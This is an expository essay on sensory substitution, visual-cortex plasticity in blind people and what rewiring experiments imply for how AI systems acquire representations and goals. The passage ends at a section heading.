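Two findings about faces seem to conflict, but both can be right because the two groups studied lacked different kinds of visual experience. Arcaro and colleagues studied monkeys that could see but had been raised without seeing faces, and concluded that monkeys must see faces to develop face patches. Ratan Murty and colleagues found a face area in people who had never seen anything.

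The monkeys had seen almost everything except faces, and they could not touch other monkeys' faces either. The blind people had no vision, but all their lives they had heard people's voices and could sometimes touch their faces. Experience of faces may therefore be necessary, but it may not matter which sense supplies it. Training can also supply this experience. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, found a preference for faces in the fusiform cortex of blind adults who had learned to recognise faces from sound patterns.

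On this reading, early connections and maps determine where a face area can form, but whether one forms depends on experience. The monkeys had normal maps, and presumably most of their long-range connections were normal too, yet they didn't develop normal face patches. This is evidence against any view that connections alone are enough. The results from blind participants are evidence against the opposite view, that the area must learn from images at the centre of gaze. Those results don't rule out a role for the map of visual space itself, because its layout survives blindness.

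Competition could also explain the difference. The monkeys saw hands and objects every day, which may have left less cortex available for faces, even though hand regions had probably not taken over the area that usually responds to faces. In a blind person, no images compete for the same cells, so even occasional contact with faces might be enough.

Two further differences make the comparison less exact. People may have stronger links than monkeys do between the face area and the networks for language and social understanding. Arcaro and colleagues also tested the monkeys' face regions only with pictures, not with touch or voices, so they could have missed a weak response to faces through another sense.

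McGovern Institute's *A key brain region responds to faces similarly in infants and adults* (2021) reports that the face area is already working in babies, but this doesn't settle the matter because babies see faces from their first day. A better test would be to raise monkeys that see everything except faces but regularly handle other monkeys' faces in the dark. They should develop regions that respond to the feel of faces if experience through any sense is enough, but the handling should make little difference if competition from other images prevents face patches.

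## Devices that deliver images through sound or touch

Blind people's responses to everyday sounds show little about what their visual cortex would do with an image, because a sound such as a dog's bark doesn't share the spatial structure of a picture of a dog. Sensory substitution devices provide a closer test because they turn a camera image into sounds or touches by a fixed rule that keeps much of the image's spatial structure. If an area of cortex prefers the shape of a letter even when the letter arrives as sound, that preference can't depend on anything specific to light. Researchers can also control what a person learns through the device and for how long.

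### From a dental chair to the tongue

Active Archives' *A vision substitution system* reproduces a 1969 description of the device that Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built into a dental chair. The device pressed 400 small tips against the sitter's back in a 20-by-20 grid, 12 millimetres apart. The sitter aimed a television camera at objects on a table, and the tips vibrated in the pattern of the image. *Sensory Substitution Systems Using the Skin for the Input to the Brain* reports that blind people learned within a few hours to identify geometric forms, everyday objects, photographs of faces and words in block letters. Bach-y-Rita, who concluded that "we see with our brain, not our eyes", adds in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness* that they could catch a ball rolling across a table.

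The tongue display is a smaller successor, with 144 electrodes on a plate three centimetres square. With either device, neighbouring points in the image stay neighbours on the skin. Sound can't preserve the layout so directly, because the ear sorts signals along only one dimension, frequency. A device that uses sound therefore has to convey the second dimension another way.

### How the vOICe turns a picture into sound

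The vOICe, which the Dutch researcher Peter Meijer described in 1992, uses time. Its website, The vOICe, explains that the program divides a photograph into 64 rows and 64 columns, with 16 shades of grey. It then plays the columns one after another from left to right, usually taking about a second. Higher pixels give higher notes, brighter pixels give louder ones, and all the pixels in a column sound together like a chord. While the scan is at column j, the sound is roughly

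s(t) = Σᵢ bᵢⱼ sin(2πfᵢt)

where bᵢⱼ is the brightness of the pixel in row i and fᵢ is that row's frequency. Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility*, used frequencies from 500 hertz at the bottom to 5,000 at the top, with each row higher than the one below by the same ratio.

Suppose the picture has only four rows and four columns, and shows a white letter L on black, with the right half of its foot in grey. Each row's frequency is then about 2.15 times that of the row below, and a one-second scan gives this:

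| Row's frequency | 0–0.25 s | 0.25–0.5 s | 0.5–0.75 s | 0.75–1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Hz | loud | silent | silent | silent |
| 2,321 Hz | loud | silent | silent | silent |
| 1,077 Hz | loud | silent | silent | silent |
| 500 Hz | loud | loud | soft | soft |

The listener hears the L as a four-note chord, then the lowest note alone, which fades halfway through the scan. The upright becomes a short chord and the foot a long single note, although they look like the same kind of line turned 90 degrees. So the conversion preserves the positions of the points but not the similarity between vertical and horizontal lines.

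The vOICe also loses much of an image's detail. IEEE Spectrum's *sight for sore ears* compares the system's 4,096 pixels with 300,000 in a standard computer image, and its four bits per pixel with 24 or more. The basic version has no colour, and motion appears only as a difference between one second's sound and the next. Adding pixels would not help much, since The vOICe's *Image to Sound Mapping* puts the limit at about 60 by 60 for a one-second scan. Shorter notes have less definite frequencies. Each column lasts about 16 milliseconds, which blurs its notes by roughly 1/0.016, or about 60 hertz. Near the bottom of a 64-row picture, neighbouring rows are only about 19 hertz apart, so their notes overlap.

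Meijer (1992) defended this simple code in *An Experimental System for Auditory Image Representations*, arguing that a cleverer one might filter out important clues and be harder to learn. The program doesn't recognise anything in the picture, so if there is a face, the listener has to find it in the sound.

Which code a device uses may matter less than whether the code is systematic. Kucinkas and colleagues gave 60 sighted adults less than half an hour to learn simple black-and-white shapes. One group heard the usual conversion, another heard it with the axes swapped, so that pitch meant left or right and time meant up or down, and a third learned an arbitrary tone for each shape. On the later test, the group with the usual conversion scored 34 percentage points higher than the group with arbitrary tones, and the group with swapped axes scored 25 points higher. The difference between the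 two systematic codes was not statistically significant, but with only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a real advantage. Kucinkas and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which swapping the axes made the sounds harder to interpret.

Users who succeed this quickly may be working out the picture from the rules rather than perceiving in a new way. Kim and Zatorre (2008) found that sighted people who had only been told the rules did as well as people with a little training.

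### Bodies and letters

Blind people rarely learn the shape of another person's whole body, so bodies are a good test of what a device can add. In *Visual Cortex Extrastriate Body-Selective Area Activation in Congenitally Blind People*, Striem-Amit and Amedi (2014) studied seven adults born blind who had trained on the vOICe for about 70 hours, including about ten on body shapes. The participants learned to recognise and copy a silhouette's posture.

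In the scanner, they listened to silhouettes they had not heard before, and to faces, objects and textures. The extrastriate body area, a part of the visual cortex that responds more strongly to bodies than to other categories in sighted people, had an average response of 0.72 to bodies and between 0.43 and 0.50 to the other categories. They heard all the categories through the same device, so neither sound in general nor the effort of decoding it explains the difference. The match with sighted people was incomplete, because the peak of the preference lay 1.25 centimetres further back and a second body region, in the fusiform gyrus, responded to bodies no more strongly than to the other categories.

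Striem-Amit and Amedi infer that innate constraints prepare the area for bodies, since their participants had so little experience of body shapes. But the participants were adults who had lived in their own bodies and touched other people's, and that experience could have specialised the area long before the training. A study of adults shows where a developed brain processes a new kind of signal. A young brain given the same signal might develop a specialised area somewhere else.

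The same training programme included letters. *Reading with Sounds* (Striem-Amit, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) reports that six trained users identified the category of an image correctly 78% of the time. In sighted readers, the visual word form area, on the underside of the left hemisphere, responds more to written words than to other images. When the trained users listened to images, this area responded more to letters than to faces, houses, objects, bodies or textures.

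Another participant, T.B., read Braille well but had never learned the shapes of printed Hebrew letters. Striem-Amit and colleagues scanned her before and after a two-hour lesson on some of them. Before the lesson, her word area responded no more to the letters she was about to learn than to others. Afterwards, it responded more to the letters she had learned, but its response to the others had not changed. The sounds were the same in both scans, so the response must have changed because the lesson taught her what the sounds stood for.

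Which brain area responds to a sound also depends on what the listener is trying to do with it. *Color improves “visual” acuity via sound* describes an experiment in which people born blind heard the same vOICe sounds under two instructions. Identifying the object activated the lower visual areas that normally process identity, while locating it activated the upper areas that normally process position. Because the sounds were the same, their statistics alone cannot predict which area responds.

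### Shapes on the tongue and faces in sound

In *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness*, Ptito, Matteau and colleagues (2012) taught eight people with no memory of sight and ten blindfolded sighted people to recognise a square, a triangle, a rectangle and a letter E with the tongue display. Both groups learned equally fast over ten sessions of about 15 minutes each. Participants had to score 85% correct in two consecutive sessions before they were scanned. During the scans, only the blind group activated large parts of the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain. Both groups activated a region further forward that also responds when people feel or see objects.

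This is weaker evidence about shape than the vOICe studies provide, because Ptito and colleagues compared the task with rest. During the task, people also had to pay attention, make a decision and remember which of four buttons to press, and blind people's visual cortex responds to demanding tasks of many kinds. But the change took only a few days, which Ptito and colleagues think is too short for new long-range connections to grow, so the signals probably used existing ones, as Makin and Krakauer would expect.

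Faces are harder to convey. Arbel and colleagues trained seven expert users, all blind from birth, for about 12 hours on six cartoon faces from a children's guessing game. They used EyeMusic, a device that resembles the vOICe but plays each colour on a different instrument. The participants learned each face in horizontal strips before hearing the whole. Afterwards, their fusiform cortex responded more to these faces than to scrambled versions, and more than to new or upside-down faces. Familiarity could explain the stronger response than to new or upside-down faces, because the training used only upright faces. Hand gestures also activated the region, apparently less strongly, but voices did not, even though blind people mostly recognise others by voice. The region therefore seems to respond to something about shape rather than to anything that identifies a person.

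Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, reached a similar result with a different device, which gives every pixel its own frequency and lets users explore an image by moving their heads. Six people who had been blind since before the age of two, three of them from birth, trained for ten hours on simple drawings of faces, houses and geometric shapes, and by the end identified more than 85% correctly. In the scanner, they judged whether two drawings were the same, for example two happy faces or a happy and a sad one. Plaza and colleagues recorded each drawing with two different scanning paths, so participants couldn't do this just by matching the sounds. The left fusiform face area responded more strongly to the faces.

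### Sighted people who learned Braille

If these responses depended on blindness, sighted people should not develop them. Siuda-Krzywicka, Bola and colleagues (2016), in *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers*, followed 29 sighted adults through a nine-month course in reading Braille by touch, with about 20 minutes of blindfolded practice a day. By the end, participants read six words a minute on average, though some could read none and the fastest read 17.

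After the course, the difference between the word area's responses to Braille words and to meaningless dots had grown. The response to Braille words was stronger and the response to meaningless dots was weaker, but neither change was significant by itself. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues found no comparable increase in the touch cortex, or in the word area's response to printed words. The participants could see throughout, so people can acquire such a response without losing the area's normal input. However, the word area was already a reading area, and the participants used it for reading. Makin and Krakauer's second criterion for reorganisation is a new computation, and it is not obvious that this experiment shows one.

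### Does the activity do anything?

A sighted person who feels a Braille letter may picture it, and picturing letters activates visual cortex. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues found that the Braille course did not change the activity produced by imagining Braille, and that this activity did not correlate with reading speed. These findings make imagery a less likely explanation, but their argument from magnetic stimulation is weaker. They stimulated the word area in nine participants, which lowered accuracy with Braille words, and reasoned that this would not have happened if the area's activity were only a by-product of imagery. But a person who reads by picturing the dots would also read worse if stimulation disturbed the picture. These participants knew what the dots looked like because they had checked their exercises by eye every day.

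People born blind can't picture a letter as a sighted person does, but they can imagine how it feels or sounds. Striem-Amit and colleagues tested whether such imagery could explain the word area's response to vOICe letters. The area responded more when participants heard vOICe letters than when they imagined the same letters in Braille or as vOICe sounds. It also responded more to vOICe letters than to the letters' spoken names, so silent naming is unlikely to account for the result.

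Naming is a bigger problem for the face studies. Plaza and colleagues told participants which drawings were faces, and Arbel and colleagues taught them a name for each cartoon character. An area that stores knowledge about faces might respond once the listener has decided that a sound represents a face, without helping to work out the shape. One could test this by teaching some blind people the same sound patterns as abstract designs, scanning them, then telling them the designs are faces and scanning them again. If the area analyses facial shape, it should respond more strongly to these patterns than to others in both scans.

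A study with six or seven participants can find an effect that appears in everyone, but it can't measure its size well or show much about how blind people differ. The groups are also less independent than the number of publications suggests. Amedi is an author of the studies of bodies, letters, cartoon faces and sighted Braille readers, and the first two used the same training programme. Plaza and colleagues' result is valuable partly because it came from another laboratory.

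There are few causal tests, and their results conflict. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues' magnetic pulses had no significant effect at two sites other than the word area, but the difference between sites was not significant, so we can't conclude from the experiment that the word area in particular was necessary. *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* reports that after five days of wearing a blindfold, sighted people became worse at telling Braille characters apart when pulses were applied over the occipital cortex. A day after the blindfold came off, the pulses had no effect, but the skill remained. The visual cortex had apparently been helping with the task, but the skill must have been stored elsewhere.

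*Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes an expert blind reader who completely lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged her occipital cortex on both sides. In the *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2022 Meeting*, however, Silson, Gouws and colleagues report on a reader with very poor sight whose visual cortex responded to Braille characters but was not causally involved in telling them apart. Kucinkas and colleagues cite work in which pulses over the occipital cortex disrupted people's ability to interpret sounds from the vOICe device. That suggests some part of the region contributes, but it does not show that the body area is needed to recognise bodies, or the face area to recognise faces.

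### Seeing, hearing or something else

Bach-y-Rita's remark about seeing with the brain raises the question of what it is like to use such a device. The philosophers Susan Hurley and Alva Noë asked, more generally, what a person experiences when an area of cortex receives signals from a source other than its usual one. They called it cortical dominance if the area determines the character of the experience, and cortical deference if the source of the signals does. The rewired ferrets seem to show deference, because they grouped a light whose signals reached their auditory cortex with other lights.

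Devices make the question harder because the signals start at a camera and then pass through an ear or a patch of skin. Device researchers also use the terms differently. Pesnot Lerousseau, Arnold and Auvray (2021), in *Training-induced plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device*, explain that in this research "dominance" means that the experience stays auditory or tactile, and "deference" that it becomes visual. So if sound activates a blind user's visual cortex, Hurley and Noë's cortical dominance predicts a visual experience, which device researchers call deference.

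The most direct evidence comes from stimulating the visual cortex of people who had trained with the tongue display. *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* reports that before training, nobody felt anything on the tongue. After training, stimulation produced feelings there in three of eight people blind from early in life and one of five who had lost their sight later. The researchers concluded that it produced touch sensations but no visual ones, which counts against the idea that activity in the visual cortex always feels like seeing. People born blind might not recognise a visual experience, so the person who had once been able to see is especially informative. But most participants in both groups felt nothing on the tongue, so little can be concluded about them.

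However, some long-term vOICe users report seeing colours or textures. Even ordinary hearing can produce an experience that seems to come from another sense. Many blind people detect obstacles from echoes, and *Brain-Machine Interfaces to Assist the Blind* (Ptito, Bleau and colleagues, 2021) recounts that this ability was long known as "facial vision" because it felt like pressure on the face. People did not know that it depended on hearing until experimenters plugged blind participants' ears and the ability disappeared.

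Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues looked for signs of vision in behaviour instead of relying only on reports. They trained 16 sighted adults on the vOICe for three hours, then asked them to identify the sounds of four tilted lines while an irrelevant line appeared on a screen. After training, the line on the screen affected how accurately they identified the sounds, which suggests that the sounds and the sight of a line now shared some processing. How well participants learned and what they experienced also depended on how good their hearing was. The researchers conclude that using the device draws on both hearing and vision. However, the participants already knew what a tilted line looks like, so the result may not extend to people who have never seen one.

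Hurley and Noë suggested that the character of an experience depends on how the signals change as the perceiver moves. On this view, a user whose camera turns with their head might come to experience something like seeing, while someone who hears a recording of the same sounds would not. If they are right, brain scans could miss the effect, because people have to lie still in a scanner. Plaza and colleagues' participants explored the drawings by moving their heads during training but heard only recordings during the scan.

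### Outside the laboratory

Striem-Amit's doctoral thesis reports that trained blind users of the vOICe could score above the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness on a standard test of visual acuity. The test measures how much detail a person can extract from a test image, but it doesn't measure how well they can use the device for tasks such as crossing a road.

Few blind people use the devices in daily life. Striem-Amit and Amedi acknowledged in 2014 that the blind community had never widely adopted them. *iReach* reported the same in 2025 and attributes it to the amount of sound or touch, which tends to overload the user. A 2026 review, *Advances in Technology-Assisted Visual Rehabilitation Therapies*, reports that people born blind have learned to recognise complex shapes, including faces and emotions, with EyeMusic. The everyday improvements it describes, in reading, recognising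 faces and getting about, were in people who had lost part of their sight to macular degeneration and used eSight, a different kind of device.

Ptito, Bleau and colleagues wrote in a 2021 review that the white cane remains the main aid for blind people worldwide, even though it doesn't detect obstacles at head height. They also noted that training in independent travel teaches people to use echoes and other surrounding sounds along with the cane. A device that plays a new chord every few milliseconds can make those sounds harder to hear.

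## The argument from rewired brains to AI systems

The rewired ferrets and the tongue display both appear in an argument about artificial intelligence. Jeff Hawkins's popular book *On Intelligence* (2004) presented the ferrets as evidence that the whole cortex runs a single learning algorithm. According to Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), the book spread this idea among AI researchers and probably helped lead to deep learning, the training of artificial networks with many layers. If the same tissue learns to see or to hear depending on which nerve reaches it, then the data seem to determine most of what it learns, and one might expect the same of an artificial network.

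### Cannell's universal learner

Cannell contrasts two views of the mind. Evolved modularity, which the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby popularised, treats the mind as a collection of specialised programs that natural selection built for tasks like recognising faces or choosing a mate. Cannell's own view, the universal learning hypothesis, is that people learn all their significant mental algorithms, and that only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough architecture and a small library of simple circuits are innate.

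Cannell's evidence includes the ferrets, people who learned to use signals delivered to the tongue, and blind people who find their way by clicking and listening for echoes. Cannell puts particular weight on the echolocators because they must coordinate hearing and movement with very short delays, using repurposed visual cortex. In reply to a critic, Cannell called the three findings together "decisive" against evolved modularity, at least in the cortex.

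The rewiring experiments are decisive only against the strict view that each cortical region depends on complex innate circuitry for one particular task. Another reader asked whether the experiments had only moved signals between areas that all process sensory input, and whether anyone had turned, say, motor cortex into a sensory area. Cannell couldn't name a case. The closest candidate is probably the visual cortex of people born blind, which responds to grammar and arithmetic, but that is also the most disputed finding about them.

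Cannell goes much further and writes that, in the end, data "is all that matters". A universal learner trained on images becomes a visual system, and one trained on Atari games learns to play them. But a game-playing program learns from the score as well as the screen, and Cannell's own definition of a universal learner consists of a prior (its initial bias towards some solutions), a utility function and a learning algorithm, without mentioning data. Cannell also writes that babies are born with simple taste preferences, which experience refines until some adults enjoy coffee.

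So the slogan is more accurate about abilities than about goals. Even Cannell's plan for making AI benevolent involves more than choosing data. Developers would raise AI systems in simulated worlds, test different architectures along with different upbringings, and keep the combinations that turned out well. They would still need to work out how to give the systems the right values.

### A learner and the circuits that steer it

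Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, also thinks the cortex learns nearly everything it does, but separates it sharply from the parts of the brain that don't. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022), Byrnes says that a system learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones. A network with random starting weights and a blank flash drive both fit this definition. Byrnes proposes that the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions) all learn from scratch. Together they make up about 90% of the human brain. The brainstem and hypothalamus do useful things from birth.

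In this theory, genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns at each age, so it is not a blank-slate theory. Byrnes would still say that the cortex learns from scratch if it ran 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places. What an animal learns also doesn't have to come from its environment. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but contains no instructions for producing one. The rest of its brain could learn to produce the song by trial and error, even if the bird never heard another bird.

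One argument for the hypothesis is that the cortex looks broadly similar everywhere, yet different areas do very different things, which is easier to explain if they learn what they do. Another is that some wiring seems to be random at a fine scale. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations, and Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify each connection. If the mixing is random, later cells have to learn which combinations are useful. But most of Byrnes's confidence comes from years of assuming the hypothesis and finding that it led to satisfying explanations, which others can't easily check.

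The developmental evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Byrnes's hypothesis can accommodate all of it, which also makes the hypothesis difficult to refute. Newborn macaques have maps of visual space, and ferrets reared in the dark have cells that respond most strongly to particular tilts. Byrnes could treat the maps as wiring and the tilt responses as something the cortex learned from retinal waves. The zebrafish that followed motion after days without nerve impulses aren't a counterexample either, since fish have no neocortex and Byrnes expects a brainstem to work without training.

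In a recent essay in Asterisk, the neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone sets out the two-part view for a wider audience. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have neglected training signals, the errors and rewards that drive learning. In the brain, these signals come from what Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another, even though the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. Marblestone attributes this difference to innate signals that direct the two species towards different things.

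Innate circuits can respond to things the animal has to learn about. For example, a scientist who blunders in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, though no gene contains the concept of an admired colleague. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the brain has many "Thought Assessors", circuits that each learn to predict one of the steering subsystem's signals from activity in the learning part. Babies laugh innately when they detect a hint of danger in a safe situation, such as tickling. An assessor that learns to predict laughter can gradually connect it to more abstract kinds of mild threat, including those in jokes.

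Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put its most detailed instructions there. Other researchers have identified hypothalamic circuits that make isolated mice seek company. These findings are good evidence for elaborate innate steering, but they don't show that the cortex starts out useless. Marblestone accepts that Byrnes's theory still lacks much biological and algorithmic detail. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked about the idea that the cortex has a universal learning algorithm, Marblestone said "we don't know".

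### Simple rewards and heritable values

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, also from 2022, is an account of how people could acquire complicated values from simple rewards. It assumes that the cortex starts with random connections at a fine scale, that it learns by predicting what comes next, and that innate circuits reinforce whatever thoughts and actions led to a reward.

Suppose a baby drinks juice and the sugar triggers a reward. The baby becomes more likely to reach for juice it can see. Later, when the baby can keep track of things out of sight, the same reward strengthens plans for finding juice. The result is a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that is strongest in situations like the ones that formed it. The shard favours juice rather than the reward signal because the baby was thinking about juice when the reward arrived. Pope and Turner use the same idea to explain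 why most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would give what the shoes cost to save a child far away.

Turner thinks the innate rewards are simple because it isn't predictable in advance which neurons will come to represent death or family, so genes can't attach a fear or a liking directly to those concepts. They can attach a liking to sweetness, because signals from taste receptors arrive in a predictable place.

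The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory is too close to a blank-slate view of the mind. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences explain part of the variation in almost every behavioural trait, including political and religious attitudes. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 0.49, and growing up in the same home typically made little difference. Miller also pointed out that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He would expect heritability to fall with age if genes only set up a few rewards before birth.

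Pope replied that shard theory is about how genes influence values, and guessed that genes explain about half the variation. Byrnes found the rise with age unsurprising, because people with similar innate rewards may take years to discover the ways of life that suit them, and a child who has never met authoritarian ideas can't be drawn to them. Turner added that genes could affect mathematical talent through the settings of a learning algorithm, without encoding any mathematics.

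These replies answer most of the objection, because heritability measures where differences between people come from, not how a trait develops. Genes build feet, but the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, since most people with fewer lost one to an accident or some other outside cause. High heritability also doesn't show that input is unimportant, because if all the children in a study grow up hearing speech, hearing speech can't explain how they differ.

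Miller's evidence is a bigger problem for the claim that data explain most of the differences between learners. That claim may be true of language models, but twin studies suggest it isn't true of people. Even here the comparison is imperfect, because people choose much of their own input. Genes that affect what someone enjoys also affect what they read and whom they meet.

### The argument in premises

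Cannell, Byrnes, Pope and Turner all give innate rewards an important role, so none of them fully supports the argument that people often draw from the ferrets. It goes roughly like this:

1. Input decides what a cortical area does.
2. So a general learner's content comes from its data.
3. Artificial networks are general learners.
4. So their training data fix their representations and goals.

Input affects what a cortical area does, but there is good evidence that input alone doesn't determine this. In deaf cats, auditory areas that normally locate sounds helped to locate lights. Kittens raised among stripes of one tilt still had cells that responded to tilts they had never seen. A blind woman's word area responded more strongly to some letter sounds after she learned what they stood for, although the sounds hadn't changed.

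The second step extends the argument from the parts of a brain to everything a learner knows and wants. Cannell defends something like this step by estimating that 99.999% of the information in an adult mind is cultural. But the amount of information is a poor measure of its influence, since adding a single minus sign to the reward can train a chess program to lose instead of win.

Real songbirds illustrate the same point. Marblestone describes how a young bird stores a memory of an older bird's song, then practises thousands of times while dopamine cells signal whether each note comes closer to the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. The young bird's input supplies the song, but not the urge to copy it or the rule for when to stop practising.

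Artificial networks are general learners in the sense that the same basic design can learn many things. Byrnes notes that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn to generate text, images, music or robot commands. But a general learner can still tend toward some solutions over others that fit its data equally well. These tendencies may differ between an artificial network and a cortex, because the two learn differently.

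| | Cortex | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | changes at synapses, by rules that are only partly known | gradient descent, using errors traced back through every layer |
| Training signals | many, some of them specific to a species | predicting the next word, then usually rewards that developers choose |
| Learning after training | continues throughout life | the weights usually stay fixed |
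| Source of input | partly the animal's own actions | at first, mostly text that other people wrote |

Both Cannell and Byrnes think that neurons can't do standard backpropagation, which traces errors back through a network's layers. Researchers have proposed many biological substitutes, but nobody knows whether the brain uses any of them. One of Cannell's critics argued that image-recognising networks need far more labelled examples than people do, which suggests that people have stronger innate biases. Cannell replied that the human visual system also takes in a lot of data as it develops. The ferret experiments therefore don't show which solution an artificial network will learn, so researchers have to test that on networks.

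### Why the biology says little about goals

The conclusion about goals is the weakest part of the argument, because the experiments never varied the innate reward circuits, the factor most likely to matter. In the notation used earlier, the surgery on ferrets changed the input to A1 (X) and some of the wiring that carried it (A). It left unchanged the ferrets' rules for strengthening connections (U), most of their large-scale wiring and their innate reward circuits (R). People born blind and people who use substitution devices also have the usual human learning rules, general brain layout and reward circuits.

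None of these studies was designed to alter the reward system, and none tested whether basic motives such as hunger, fear or the desire for company had changed. The behavioural tests depended on such motives. An experimenter can train a ferret to go left for a light only if the ferret wants the reward. In the fear-conditioning experiments from Sur's laboratory, the warning signal took an unusual route through the brain, but the method worked only because the animals already disliked what followed the signal.

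The ferret surgery damaged the superior colliculus, which may have affected the steering subsystem. Marblestone describes the superior colliculus as a mostly innate visual system that detects motion, faces and threats for that subsystem. A rewired ferret might therefore react less strongly to an approaching predator. But the lesion would be the likely cause, so the change wouldn't show that visual input to A1 had given the ferret new goals.

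The monkeys raised without seeing faces are the closest example of a change in what an animal pursues, because they preferred to look at hands. But the staff had fed them and played with them by hand, so an ordinary liking for food and play could have become attached to hands, as shard theory would predict. Their experience changed what they found interesting, and their innate rewards probably helped determine how it changed.

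A more informative experiment would give two groups of animals the same upbringing but alter a steering circuit in one group. The hypothalamic circuits for seeking company would be a good first choice. If both groups learned to recognise the same companions but differed in how much they sought them out, the same input would have produced similar representations but different goals.

### A better case for the conclusion

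A defender of the argument could set aside the ferret experiments and rely instead on a difference between language models and brains. A child who hears an adult swear may or may not copy the word, depending partly on what the child wants. A language model in pretraining, the first stage of training, learns to predict the next word of a text. It then writes by producing the words it predicts, so it writes the kind of text it has observed.

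*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) contrasts language models with brain-like systems. When a language model's output forms part of a skilful plan, Byrnes says the model produced it almost entirely because a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. He says a brain-like system would produce it because past and present rewards had led it to want the plan to succeed. Human writing is full of people pursuing goals, so a model that imitates it can learn these patterns without being rewarded for each one. If several developers use similar architectures and the same prediction objective, differences in training text could explain much of how their pretrained models differ.

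This argument is much better than the one from ferrets, but it works only because a language model's observations affect its behaviour in a way that an animal's do not. It would apply less to a more brain-like AI system. Byrnes expects future AI to become more brain-like, with a learning part and a steering part. Marblestone notes that if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

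Even for language models, the argument covers only part of training. The people who wrote the training text have incompatible goals, and learning to predict all of them doesn't determine whose goals a model will adopt when a prompt leaves this open. Developers influence the outcome through further training, often with rewards, so explaining the model's behavior requires knowing what they rewarded as well as what text the model was trained on.

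Rewards can come from data too, since developers can train a separate model on people's ratings of sample answers and use it to score new ones. A defender could therefore count the ratings as data, but the original argument was about input alone. Including ratings changes the claim to say that inputs and objective together determine what a system learns. Experiments on rewired ferrets can't test that claim because the ferrets' innate rewards never changed.

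## Artificial networks trained on the same data

Claims about what data determine are much easier to test on artificial networks than on brains. Researchers can train the same network again with one factor changed and everything else held fixed, which is impossible with an animal such as a ferret. They can also record how every unit in the network responds to every input.

*The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (Betker, 2023) concludes that the dataset determines a model's behaviour and "nothing else" does. Betker had spent nearly a year training generative models at OpenAI and noticed that almost any model with enough weights and training time ended up at the same point if the dataset was the same. Large image generators built from convolutional networks produced the same images as those built from transformers. Models that generate an image piece by piece matched diffusion models, which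 start from random noise and remove it in steps. Betker thinks architecture and training settings affect only how efficiently a model reaches the same point.

The post contains no measurements, but its observation is plausible. The training methods all reward a model for matching the distribution of its training examples, and two models that both match it well will produce similar images. Since this objective hardly varied between the models, the observation can't show that the objective is unimportant.

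Networks can produce similar outputs while representing the data differently. The networks that Locatello and colleagues trained on toy images all learned to reproduce them, but their internal codes differed a good deal from one random seed to the next. Researchers therefore have to examine the internal codes to find out whether data determine representations.

### Comparing the insides of two networks

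Unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in another, so researchers compare relations between items instead. They show both networks the same set of n items and find, for each item, the k others that each network represents most similarly. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap between the two lists:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) is the list of item i's k nearest neighbours in network A. Suppose k is 3, and the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog are a wolf, a cat and a sofa in one network, and a wolf, a cat and a bone in the other. Two of the three neighbours match, so the overlap for that photograph is 2/3. The expected overlap between two unrelated networks is about k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items.

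The method also works for networks that take different kinds of input, provided the items come in pairs. For example, a vision model can process photographs while a language model processes their captions. Researchers can then compare the neighbours of each photograph with the neighbours of its caption.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) applied this score to 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training images. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks agreed closely with one another, while weaker models varied more. The team then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

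Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that models trained on the same data might agree because they have all learned the quirks of that dataset. A model trained only on text and one trained only on images have no such quirks in common, so their agreement is better evidence that both have captured something about the world. Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they named after Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows of the objects outside their cave.

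Another test is to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, with a simple trained connection in between. If the combined network still works, the two must represent their inputs compatibly at that point. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which this worked for networks trained on different sets of photographs. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones, which fits the finding that many learning methods produce edge filters. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applied the same technique to networks that predict how an environment will change. Several pairs of good models could still plan when joined, although architecture limited how far the models converged.

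### Why networks might converge

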